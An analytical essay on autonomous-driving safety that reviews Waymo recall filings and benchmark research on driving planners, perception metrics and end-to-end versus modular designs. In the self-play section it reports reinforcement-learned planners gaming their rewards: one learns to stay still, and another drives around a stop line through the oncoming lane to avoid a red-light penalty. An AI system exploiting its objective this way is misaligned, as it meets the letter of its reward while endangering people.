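NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles running software from before November 2024. The recall concerned collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers that an attentive human driver would normally see and avoid.

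### School buses and an old priority

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to do so. NHTSA later wrote to the company that the car had come out of a side street and passed in front of the bus.

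Waymo explained the fault that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The feature caused no known problems with stopped school buses until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then moved the car out of the way, past the school bus's flashing lights.

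A change to the world model thus made the cars less safe while, as far as the filing shows, the priority stayed the same. Waymo did not report whether the new predictor was more accurate than the old one, so the case does not show whether better world modeling made the cars less safe. The new predictor may have been better on average but worse around stopped buses, or simply worse. The conclusion that a car is holding up a bus with its stop arm out sounds like an error, since the bus isn't trying to leave, but it could have been correct if another bus was waiting behind the car. The case does show that a new predictor can trigger an existing fault in an agent's priorities.

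Waymo's remedy changed the software's priorities. The company wrote that the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for a school bus. A car should therefore stay where it is even when its software wrongly predicts that it is blocking someone. Whether a prediction error is harmless or dangerous can depend on these priorities.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions connected with the fault. It told NHTSA that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people "remained fully functional" while its cars passed the buses. This implies that good perception limits the harm a bad priority can do, which is partly true, because a car that breaks the rule but brakes for a child is less dangerous than one that doesn't see her. But the rule exists because children can appear too late for any driver to stop. According to Claims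 Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), in one of the 19 violations that the Austin school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

### After the fix

Waymo finished updating its cars on November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. The Austin school district counted five in November and another on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were loading and unloading. Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

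An event on January 12, 2026, had a different cause, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the Waymo, and nobody was hurt.

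Until the remote agent answered, the car did what decision theory recommends. It was unsure, so it took the safe action and sought more information. The answer was wrong, and the car would have been safer without it. As with the parked truck, the car drove on after a false all-clear, though this one came from a person a thousand miles away. Waymo could reduce the risk by giving its agents a better view of the scene, or by changing the planner so that, for example, the car stays put when its cameras and the agent disagree. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

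In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether Waymo's school-bus fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying it had received "no citations since March."

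The fact that most of the violations came after the fix is weak evidence that it didn't help. Waymo had broadly deployed the faulty release only in mid-September 2025, about two months before the fix, while the period after the fix may cover much of a school year. Even if the fix had halved the rate of violations, most could still have come later. The fix clearly did not end the problem, but nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can say how much it helped. The January event also shows that a violation after the fix doesn't necessarily mean the new priority failed.

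### Water, cones and an officer out of sight

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop after detecting such water on faster roads.

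Of all the recalls, this one looks most like a case where the software recognized a hazard and accepted it. But the software also had to predict what would happen if the car drove in. Slowing down helps with many hazards, but it doesn't change the depth of the water. Waymo's description fits two explanations. The software may have predicted that a slow car would get through, in which case its world model was wrong even though it had detected the flood. Or it may have predicted a real chance of losing control and gone ahead anyway, in which case the fault lay in the objective or the planner.

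The interim remedy did not depend on knowing which it was. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive, which made them less likely to encounter a flooded high-speed road but did not change how the cars make driving decisions. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

Waymo's next recall involved both kinds of fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reported that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognize the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In Phoenix in April, Waymo reviewed six events in which cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs." In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed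 lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognize the zone, and did not separate the two causes in its public account.

The June software update addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down can make a car safer when it is uncertain, even if its detection doesn't improve.

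Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25, and by the fall its cars were entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing the danger to construction workers, and Waymo then stopped its freeway service nationwide. Waymo later recalled 4,488 vehicles over the closed-lane problem and still had no final remedy at the end of November. The earlier repair had covered both faults Waymo named, but the cars still entered closed lanes, so either the repair was incomplete or Waymo had not identified every cause.

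One freeway incident shows how hard it can be to tell from outside what a car has recognized. On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car approaching the stopped line and edging toward an opening near the patrol cars until officers closed the gap. The car may have located every vehicle correctly but apparently failed to recognize that it should not drive through a gap beside patrol cars holding up traffic. It is also possible that the car recognized this but gave higher priority to making progress.

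Waymo filed the other November recall after a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and the last signal still applied. In terms of Zhu's formula, the car should have carried its belief forward from one moment to the next instead of starting again from what it could see. Uber's software, which discarded Herzberg's past movements, had a related weakness. A better world model would be a natural remedy, but a rule that a police signal stays in force until another replaces it might work just as well. Waymo completed its update on November 6, before it filed the recall.

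### What recall filings leave out

Counting the recalls by whether the hazard was misread or recognized would reveal little about how much robotaxi harm comes from poor world models. The tow truck would count as a hazard misread, the flood as a hazard recognized, and the construction zones as both.

A company files a recall when it decides, often under pressure from a regulator, that a pattern of behavior is a safety defect. A single misreading that an engineer corrects in the next routine release may never lead to a filing. Filings also leave out the many times a car detected a hazard and braked in time, which are the main evidence that good perception protects people. They are also biased because, as a company fixes its more obvious perception failures, a growing share of the remaining failures will involve priorities and unusual rules, even if perception did the most to make the cars safe.

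The wording is also Waymo's own. The company has good reason to be accurate because it is reporting to a federal regulator, but it also has lawsuits and its reputation to consider. In its reports on the pole, the school buses, the flood and the construction zones, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank or marked it as not reported. The only evidence about causes in these reports is in the short descriptions of the defect and the remedy. "Inappropriately prioritizing" could mean a badly set number in a cost function, a missing rule, or a network trained on too few construction zones, and each would need a different repair.

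The remedies are somewhat more informative than the explanations because they show what Waymo thought would work. It reordered priorities for the school buses, changed both software and maps for the poles, and kept the cars away from the flood. But Waymo bundled each update with others. The school-bus release also contained "other enhancements" to behavior around buses, so even a drop in violations would not have shown that the new priority was responsible.

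### Waymo's record against human drivers

By Waymo's figures, the fleet that had these failures crashes much less than human drivers do. According to Rivers, the company said in the fall of 2026 that its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes. Around the time of the school-bus recall, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cited Waymo figures of 80% fewer crashes causing injury, 91% fewer causing serious injury, and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

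Waymo's researchers described the method in a 2025 paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must make to NHTSA. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city Waymo's cars drive. They also raised the human count of injury crashes to account for those never reported to the police. The comparison covered only ordinary streets, so it has no bearing on the freeway failures.

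Small flaws in the benchmark could not explain differences this large, so Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect less than one in a study of 56.7 million miles. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many older cars. That is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries today, but Waymo's advantage would be smaller against careful, sober drivers in new cars.

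Waymo makes similar claims about single crashes. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing one injury, and NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). By Waymo's account, the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. According to Waymo's model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, fast perception prevented a much worse injury. But 17 mph may still have been too fast beside parked vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. As with the parked truck, the car's speed depended on the probability the software assigned to a hidden child and the weight it gave to hitting one.

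Phil Koopman, an engineer and Waymo critic who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's cars violate the school-bus rule perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. He calls the analysis "back-of-the-envelope", and it could be well off, since cameras on Austin's buses catch violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere. A reader replied to his post by asking whether fewer deaths overall would be worth worse performance in a few rare situations. Waymo's cars could violate the school-bus rule more often than human drivers and still cause fewer deaths overall, because almost none of the failures behind Waymo's recalls injured anyone, and passing a school bus without hitting a child doesn't count as a crash.

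Koopman also argues that if the school-bus behavior was new in the fall of 2025, different software drove the earlier safe miles, so those miles did not predict how the new software would behave around buses. Waymo confirmed in its recall filing that the behavior first appeared with the August 2025 release. A good average safety record over tens of millions of miles is still evidence about the next release, because most of the software carries over, but it is weakest for rare situations that a new predictor may handle differently.

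Even a perfectly measured safety advantage over human drivers would not show that better world modeling produced it, because comparisons of whole systems don't isolate one cause. Waymo's cars have laser scanners, radar and cameras covering every direction, but they also have no driver who might be drunk, texting or angry, and their designers may accept more delay for a lower risk of a crash than many human drivers would.

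## Driving programs given perfect knowledge of the scene

Researchers can give a planner the exact state of a simulated street, which is impossible on a real one. If driving programs crash mainly because they misperceive things, exact state should prevent most of their crashes. It made little difference in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, the most direct test of this idea. But the planners in that test drove badly even with perfect information, and the best planners that other teams have trained on exact state rarely hit anyone.

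### Swapping inputs between two planners

The researchers used CARLA, an open-source simulator with three-dimensional streets, moving traffic and vehicle physics. They trained each planner on 950 recorded scenes from 12 simulated towns, then tested it on 220 other routes, five for each of 44 situations. The situations include a highway cut-in, a parked car whose door opens, and a pedestrian who steps out.

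Driving Score is the percentage of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. Under CARLA's standard rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits a pedestrian and runs a red light therefore scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 35. Success Rate is a stricter measure, the share of routes that the car finishes without any infraction other than driving too slowly.

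The researchers then exchanged the inputs of PLUTO, which was designed for exact state, and the camera-based VAD.

| Planner | Input | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| PLUTO | Exact state | 64.74 |
| PLUTO | VAD's camera features | 61.37 |
| VAD | Exact state | 48.76 |
| VAD | Cameras | 44.31 |
| VAD, with changes to its modeling and training | Cameras | 56.38 |

PLUTO scored about three points lower without the exact state of the scene, and VAD scored about four points higher with it. VAD gained 12 points when the researchers kept its camera input and made three other changes. They had it predict positions directly instead of a chain of small displacements, which raised its score to 47.48. They gave planning errors more weight in training, because the original formula had diluted them at least sixfold. They also made the planner ignore anything that perception had detected with less than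 50% confidence. This last change is only partly a change to planning, since it also affects what the planner receives from perception.

The researchers conclude that exact inputs give no large inherent advantage over learned perception in this setting. Both differences are small enough that chance could account for much of them, since CARLA results vary from run to run. The paper gives no margins of error for the swaps. VAD scored 38.65 in the main comparison and 44.31 with the perception module that the researchers used for the swaps, a bigger change than exact state produced. Training PLUTO's planner on camera features may also have taught it to allow for errors in those features, as joint training of perception and planning is meant to do.

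In the same paper, however, another planner improved greatly with better information. Diffusion Planner also works from exact data, but it describes every lane with 20 points, regardless of the lane's length. More than a fifth of the lanes in these towns are over 100 meters long, so few of the points fell near the car. When the researchers placed all 20 on the stretch around the car, the planner's score rose from 37.80 to 58.78. The simulator's map was exact both times, but at first the planner received only a coarse description of the road it was on. Better information can evidently produce a large gain if the old information was poor where the car needed it. VAD's camera features were apparently already good enough for a planner of PLUTO's quality.

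### Collisions behind the score

Driving Score also rewards progress, so these results don't show whether the driving was safer. The paper gives no collision counts for the swapped planners, but its appendix breaks down the original planners' scores by situation.

On the five routes where something crosses the road in front of the car, PLUTO, Diffusion Planner and BEV-RGB all averaged exactly 50.0. A car that finished every route and hit one pedestrian on each would get that score. Other combinations of results could also average 50, but it would be odd for three planners to get the same average by chance. PLUTO also averaged 50.0 on routes where a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles. If this reading is right, these planners hit people whose exact position and speed they had been given.

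The results for emergency braking follow the same pattern. PLUTO succeeded on 28% of the routes that require it. Two camera systems, VAD and UniAD, succeeded on 30% and 40%, and DriveAdapter, which has cameras and a laser scanner, succeeded on 65%. Missing information can't explain PLUTO's result. These figures aren't collision rates, because a route can fail for reasons other than a crash.

The researchers measured collisions on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real driving. Each planner lays out a path for the next four seconds, and other road users move as they did in the recording. On a scale where 100 means no at-fault collisions, the planners given the recorded scene data included PLUTO, which scored 97.4, Diffusion Planner, which scored 98.0, and BEV-Mask, which scored 88.4. Four systems that rely on their own sensors scored between 97.4 and 97.9. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner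 therefore had about as many at-fault collisions as the sensor-based systems, while BEV-Mask had several times as many.

The scene data probably did help cars stay on the road. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner scored above 97 for keeping to the drivable area, against 92 or 93 for the sensor-based systems. The systems also differ in design, which could account for some of the gap.

A list of objects can also leave out details a camera would show, such as a pedestrian's wave. The researchers tested this by adding a front camera to the planners that had exact data. In CARLA, most of the planners got slightly worse, either because the list was complete enough or because they used the images poorly. On NAVSIM's real images, three of the five planners improved, and BEV-Mask's collision score rose from 88.4 to 93.0.

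### What a weak planner hides

PLUTO, the best of the five planners with exact input, failed on 64% of the routes. Two camera-based systems, SimLingo and HiP-AD, scored 85.07 and 86.77 on the same routes and failed on about a third of them. A program can therefore drive these routes much better than PLUTO with less information, so PLUTO's main problem must be its planning. The comparison doesn't show that cameras are better than exact state, because the two systems differ from PLUTO in too many other ways.

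A planner this weak would hide most of the benefit of better perception. Suppose perception errors alone would cause failure on one route in ten, regardless of the planner's other mistakes. A planner that succeeds on 36% of routes with exact input would then succeed on about 32% (0.36 × 0.9) with its own perception, so perfect perception would remove about one failure in twenty. A planner that succeeds on 98% of routes with exact input would succeed on about 88% with the same perception errors, and removing those errors would prevent five failures out of six. The swap between PLUTO and VAD measures the value of perception to weak planners, but a company about to put cars on the road needs to know its value to strong ones.

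Much of the weakness may come from how these planners learned. All five learned by imitating recorded driving. A planner that only imitates gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Once it drifts from the recorded path, it faces situations its training examples don't cover, and the errors build up.

### Planners that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program instead drives in the simulator itself and adjusts its behavior according to the reward it receives. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained a planner this way on exact state. Its reward at each moment is

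$$r_t = RC_t \cdot \prod p_t - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car has just completed. Each $p_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the car loses everything it could still have earned, and it also incurs a small final penalty $T$.

The researchers compared CaRL with four other planners on 36 routes full of staged hazards. All five had exact state.

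| Planner | Method | Driving Score | Pedestrians hit per km | Vehicles hit per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation | 62 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 0.97 | 2.55 |

Roach hit pedestrians about 45 times as often as CaRL, although both had exact knowledge of the scene and were trained with reinforcement learning. Perfect knowledge of the present is therefore not enough to make a planner safe. Driving Score also doesn't reliably reflect pedestrian safety. CaRL and PlanT scored two points apart, but PlanT hit seven times as many pedestrians per kilometer as CaRL.

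PDM-Lite had the fewest collisions. It receives the type and settings of each staged hazard in advance, which gives it information about the future that the other planners lack. This is some evidence that better prediction prevents crashes, but PDM-Lite also drives more slowly than CaRL, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4, and follows special rules for particular hazards, both of which may also have reduced collisions.

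Jaeger and colleagues also varied the reward while still giving the planner the exact state of the scene. With small training batches, the planner got a Driving Score of 34 with Roach's more complicated reward and 21 with the simpler one. With batches four times as large, it scored 2 with Roach's reward and 38 with the simpler one. The planner that scored 2 had learned to stay still on many routes. This made it useless as a driver, but not especially dangerous. Training the simpler design on 30 times as much experience, in still larger batches, then raised its score from 31 to 64. Because the planner always had the exact state, all these changes came from its objective and training.

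*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used far more experience, training a neural network on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving without any data from human drivers. The simulator, GigaFlow, runs up to 150 road users together. The same network controls all of them and learns from what happens to each. The road users have different reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. Each receives the positions and speeds of those nearby, with some noise and gaps, but not their destinations or reward weights.

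The researchers also tested the network on three benchmarks it had not trained on. On a set of long CARLA routes, with slower traffic than the routes in the table above, it hit 0.08 vehicles and 0.02 pedestrians per kilometer. The strongest earlier rule-based program, also given exact state, hit 0.20 vehicles per kilometer and no pedestrians. On nuPlan, which recreates recorded traffic, GigaFlow's network had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. In Waymax, a similar simulator from Waymo, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the network's fault.

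They traced nine of the 15 nuPlan collisions to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, such as a road user who appears inside the car. In four more, a pedestrian following a recorded path walked into the car, and in the last two another driver ran a red light. The nuPlan scenes come from real sensors, so even this "exact" state contains perception errors. Flawed data caused most of the collisions, as expected for a planner that seldom fails by itself. But a road user appearing inside the car is partly a fault of the simulation, so the share of collisions caused by flawed data could be quite different on real streets.

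GigaFlow drove over 3 million kilometers between incidents in a simulation where the same network, set to drive cautiously, controlled every car. Because of that setup, this figure is less informative about real roads than GigaFlow's others.

A later attempt to reproduce these results is the clearest evidence here that a driving program can have a much lower Driving Score without colliding more often. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained much smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia. On CARLA's standard test routes, their better network got a Driving Score of 29, against 93 for GigaFlow's, but it hit 0.02 vehicles per kilometer, against 0.07. Neither network hit a pedestrian. Sisask and colleagues describe the two networks' collision records across all three sets of CARLA routes as broadly similar.

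The missing 64 points came largely from red lights, stop signs and wrong turns. About 84% of the red-light violations they inspected happened when a light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, which CARLA penalizes and their own simulator did not. The car's reward penalized only crossing the line, so in the remaining 16% the car drove around it through the oncoming lane, which is dangerous even when nobody is coming.

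Neither GigaFlow's developers nor CaRL's replaced the exact state with learned perception, so we don't know how much safety their planners would lose if they did. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensors can supply the state these planners need. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) moves this kind of training to camera-like images, which should make it easier to compare driving from exact state with driving from learned perception.

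### Which perception errors change driving

Standard measures of perception count errors without asking what the car will do about them. If a detector finds 19 of 20 objects, it gets the same credit whether it missed a parked car far behind or a child just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed letting a planner decide how much each error matters. They first trained a neural planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car would go over the next four seconds. To score a detector, they run this planner twice, once with the true objects in the scene and once with the detector's output, and measure how far the two plans differ:

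$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat{o})\big)$$

Here $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the car's position $\Delta$ seconds from now, $o^*$ stands for the true objects, and $\hat{o}$ for the detected ones. The planner gives each possible position a probability, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so a perfect detector scores zero.

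The score penalized missing a near or fast vehicle more than missing a distant or slow one, although nobody programmed it to. Philion and colleagues also showed people scenes on which their score and the standard ones disagreed, and people agreed with theirs 79% of the time. But the score has the weaknesses of its planner, so if the planner ignores pedestrians, a detector isn't penalized for missing them all.

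A changed plan isn't always a worse one. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) compares a car that harmlessly makes a wide detour around a traffic cone that isn't there with one that shifts slightly to the right and hits a real cone. The first car's plan changes much more. The paper proposes measuring how much an error changes the expected utilities of the car's options.

In the paper's worked example, a car two meters wide is driving down the middle of a road six meters wide. A cone stands two to three meters left of the center line, but perception places it zero to one meter left. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard has −5, and driving past has 0. Given the cone's true position, the car would drive on. Given the mistaken position, driving on appears to have a utility of −10, so the car brakes unnecessarily. If perception had instead placed the cone two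 to three meters to the right, the error would have been more than twice as large, but the car would still have driven on because it would have seen room to pass. The effect of an error also depends on the objective. If hitting the cone had a utility of only −3, the car would drive on wherever perception placed the cone, because braking hard would be worse than hitting it.

Better predictions can likewise leave a car's plans almost unchanged. Ivanovic, Shkurti and colleagues (2024) compared two systems that differ in how much uncertainty they pass on from perception, such as whether an object is a pedestrian or a cyclist. One made better predictions on real driving data, but the two produced similar plans. The predictions may have improved mostly for road users who were not in the car's way.

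The test could also have missed a real difference. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, points out that the effects of slightly worse plans can't build up in open-loop tests like this one.

*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel et al., 2025) scores perception for safety without using a planner. It weights each missed object by how soon the car could hit it and how badly a collision would hurt someone. An object one second from collision gets almost full weight, while one four seconds away gets almost none. The worst miss gets 16 times the weight of an ordinary one, so that a large number of easy detections can't offset it. The score also accounts for the car's estimate of its lane, because an undetected pedestrian on the sidewalk is in much more danger if the car has mistaken the sidewalk for part of its lane. On a dataset of accident scenes, the method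 exposed dangerous errors that standard measures had missed.

Such a score depends on the researchers' judgment about what is dangerous, though not on one planner's behavior. For example, they treat any pedestrian within about five or six meters as fully critical, even one standing behind a car that is driving away.

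## Separate modules or one trained system

Researchers could swap the inputs of PLUTO and VAD only because both programs have an interface between perception and planning. Engineers decide where to put that interface, or whether to have one, and their decision affects what information reaches the planner even when the sensors stay the same.

### How a small error grows in a pipeline

A typical modular system has a detector that draws a box around each object, a tracker that links the boxes over time, a predictor that extends each track into the future, and a planner. Suppose a cyclist is riding parallel to the car, and the detector places her 30 centimeters too far from the car's lane. That error alone hardly matters, but the tracker calculates her speed by comparing this position with a correct one from half a second earlier, so it estimates that she is moving away at 0.6 meters per second.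 The predictor extends that movement for three seconds and puts her 2.1 meters farther from the lane than she will be. The planner finds plenty of room, so the car overtakes her. Every module after the detector processed its input correctly. Real trackers smooth positions over many frames, which limits how much the error grows but also makes them slower to detect a real swerve.

The interfaces also throw information away. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, so the planner never learns that the cyclist is looking over her shoulder. Uncertainty can disappear in the same way. If the car at the pedestrian crossing is 45% sure that the shape is a person, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.45 × 0.1 × 10,000, or 450, and slowing down costs 4. But if the detector reports only objects it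 is at least 50% sure of, the planner receives an empty curb and drives on. (A threshold can still be useful, since VAD drove better when it ignored doubtful detections.)

One advantage of separate modules is that engineers can read the software's list of detected objects after a crash and find the module that went wrong. The NTSB could reconstruct the last seconds before the Uber crash in such detail because the software had kept such a list.

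### Letting planning errors change perception

In an end-to-end system, perception passes the planner a large array of numbers whose meaning nobody fixed in advance. Write $\theta$ for perception's adjustable weights, $z$ for the numbers it passes on, $\tau$ for the planned path, and $L$ for the planning error, such as the distance between the planned path and a human driver's. Training changes the weights in proportion to

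$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau}\cdot\frac{\partial \tau}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The middle factor measures how much the plan depends on each number. If the cyclist's position affected the path, the correction reaches the weights that misplaced her. A parked car far behind has almost no effect on the path, so an error in its position produces almost no correction. A modular interface usually blocks the correction, because a tiny change in the weights doesn't change which label the detector picks, which makes the product zero.

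The formula also shows that if a planner has learned to ignore people at the curb, its errors won't correct perception for missing them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Plan*, likewise argue that passing corrections back to perception isn't enough, and their system instead directs perception along each candidate route.

End-to-end systems are harder to inspect. Many can still display boxes around objects, but the planner works from the underlying numbers, so a correct box doesn't prove that the planner took the object into account. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a car that runs a red light even though its planner was relying heavily on the part of the scene that contained the light.

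Hard rules are also a problem for a single trained network. Waymo described its school-bus fix as a change of priorities, which is easiest to make in software that ranks priorities explicitly. With a single network, engineers must either add training examples or penalties, retrain, and find out what else changed, or add a separate check on the network's output.

### What the extra tasks did for UniAD

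Hu, Yang and colleagues introduced UniAD in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). UniAD tracks objects, maps the road, predicts how other road users will move and which patches of ground they will occupy, and plans a path. Its parts exchange learned arrays of numbers instead of bounding boxes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point.

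Hu and colleagues trained versions of a driving network on different sets of tasks and measured how often the planned paths would have hit something in recorded drives. With planning alone, the rate was 0.77%. Adding tracking, mapping and motion prediction lowered it only to 0.72%, and adding occupancy prediction as well lowered it to 0.43%. A network that learned all five tasks side by side, without connecting them, did worse than planning alone, at 0.94%.

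Most of the gain therefore came with better prediction, but UniAD also uses the occupancy forecast in a final step that pushes the planned path away from occupied ground, so some of the improvement may come from this new way of choosing a path. UniAD is also not trained entirely as one system. Slides for Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* show that the part that turns images into an overhead view stayed frozen during joint training, so planning errors never changed it.

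These collision rates are weak evidence because they come from open-loop tests. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) found that a small network given only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, roughly matched the leading planners on collisions and distance from the human path. UniAD succeeded on just 16% of the 220 CARLA routes in closed-loop tests.

### Giving the planner less to look at

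Holtz and colleagues tested several design choices on those routes. They kept object detection but dropped UniAD's other supporting tasks, which had not clearly improved closed-loop driving in early trials.

They then froze perception and changed only how much of its output reached the planner. With the full overhead view, a grid of 10,000 cells, the car succeeded on 36% of routes. When they cut off the far left and right edges and merged the remaining cells into 375 larger patches, it succeeded on 57%. When they merged further, into 240 patches, success fell to 41%. The open-loop error barely changed between the first two versions (1.45 and 1.43 meters), so a test against recordings would not have shown the improvement.

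The whole gain came from the interface and from a planner trained to use it. Perception hadn't improved and hadn't been adjusted using planning errors. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner had been learning accidental patterns in the larger grid. Planning the route and the speed separately also reduced steering mistakes, and a planner that generates several possible paths made fewer timing mistakes. With these changes and more training routes, their final system reached 73%.

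### Planners that never learn to label the scene

"Perception-free" planners still use cameras, but they don't produce maps or lists of objects. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports that a planner trained without hand-made 3D labels had a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. This was again an open-loop test.

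More recent planners of this kind have widened the lead. On NAVSIM, DrivoR, a perception-free planner, scores 93.7 overall and 98.9 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 83.4 and 97.8 for UniAD. The gap doesn't show that labels do harm, because DrivoR also starts from a much stronger pretrained image network and rates many candidate paths before choosing one.

*NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. DrivoR compresses each camera image into 16 small summaries, which tend to duplicate one another when the network learns only from planning errors. NTR hides parts of the image during training and makes the network reconstruct their content from the summaries, which forces the summaries to retain more of the scene. The planner's design doesn't change. In Waymo's test, which scores paths using human ratings, NTR raised the overall score from 7.71 to 8.00, most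 likely because perception improved. In scenes involving pedestrians, however, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.98. Two training runs of NTR differed by 0.05 overall, so the fall could be chance, but the results show no improvement for pedestrians, the people most at risk.

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from changing the training objective. The starting network, which was similar to VAD and imitated recorded paths, succeeded on 15% of merging and overtaking routes. Training it to follow lane centers instead of copying every small deviation in the recorded path raised success to 25%, and having it choose explicitly among lanes raised it to 34%. Adding a penalty for paths that overlap the predicted positions of other road users raised it to 54%, but the same penalty without the lane training achieved only 16%. The starting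 network already produced those lanes and predictions, but imitation did little to train the planner to use them.

### Predicting the outcome of each path

Some planners draw up many candidate paths, predict what would follow from each, and take the one with the best score. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model*, this system is called WoTE. It predicts how an overhead view of the scene would look two and four seconds ahead for each of 256 paths. SafeDrive, from Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, predicts the movements of individual road users instead. Both teams added their components one at a time and tested each version on NAVSIM:

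| System | How it picks a path | Collision score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoTE | Produces one path, no scoring | 96.4 | 81.0 |
| WoTE | Scores paths from the present scene | 97.1 | 83.2 |
| WoTE | Scores paths from predicted futures as well | 98.0 | 85.6 |
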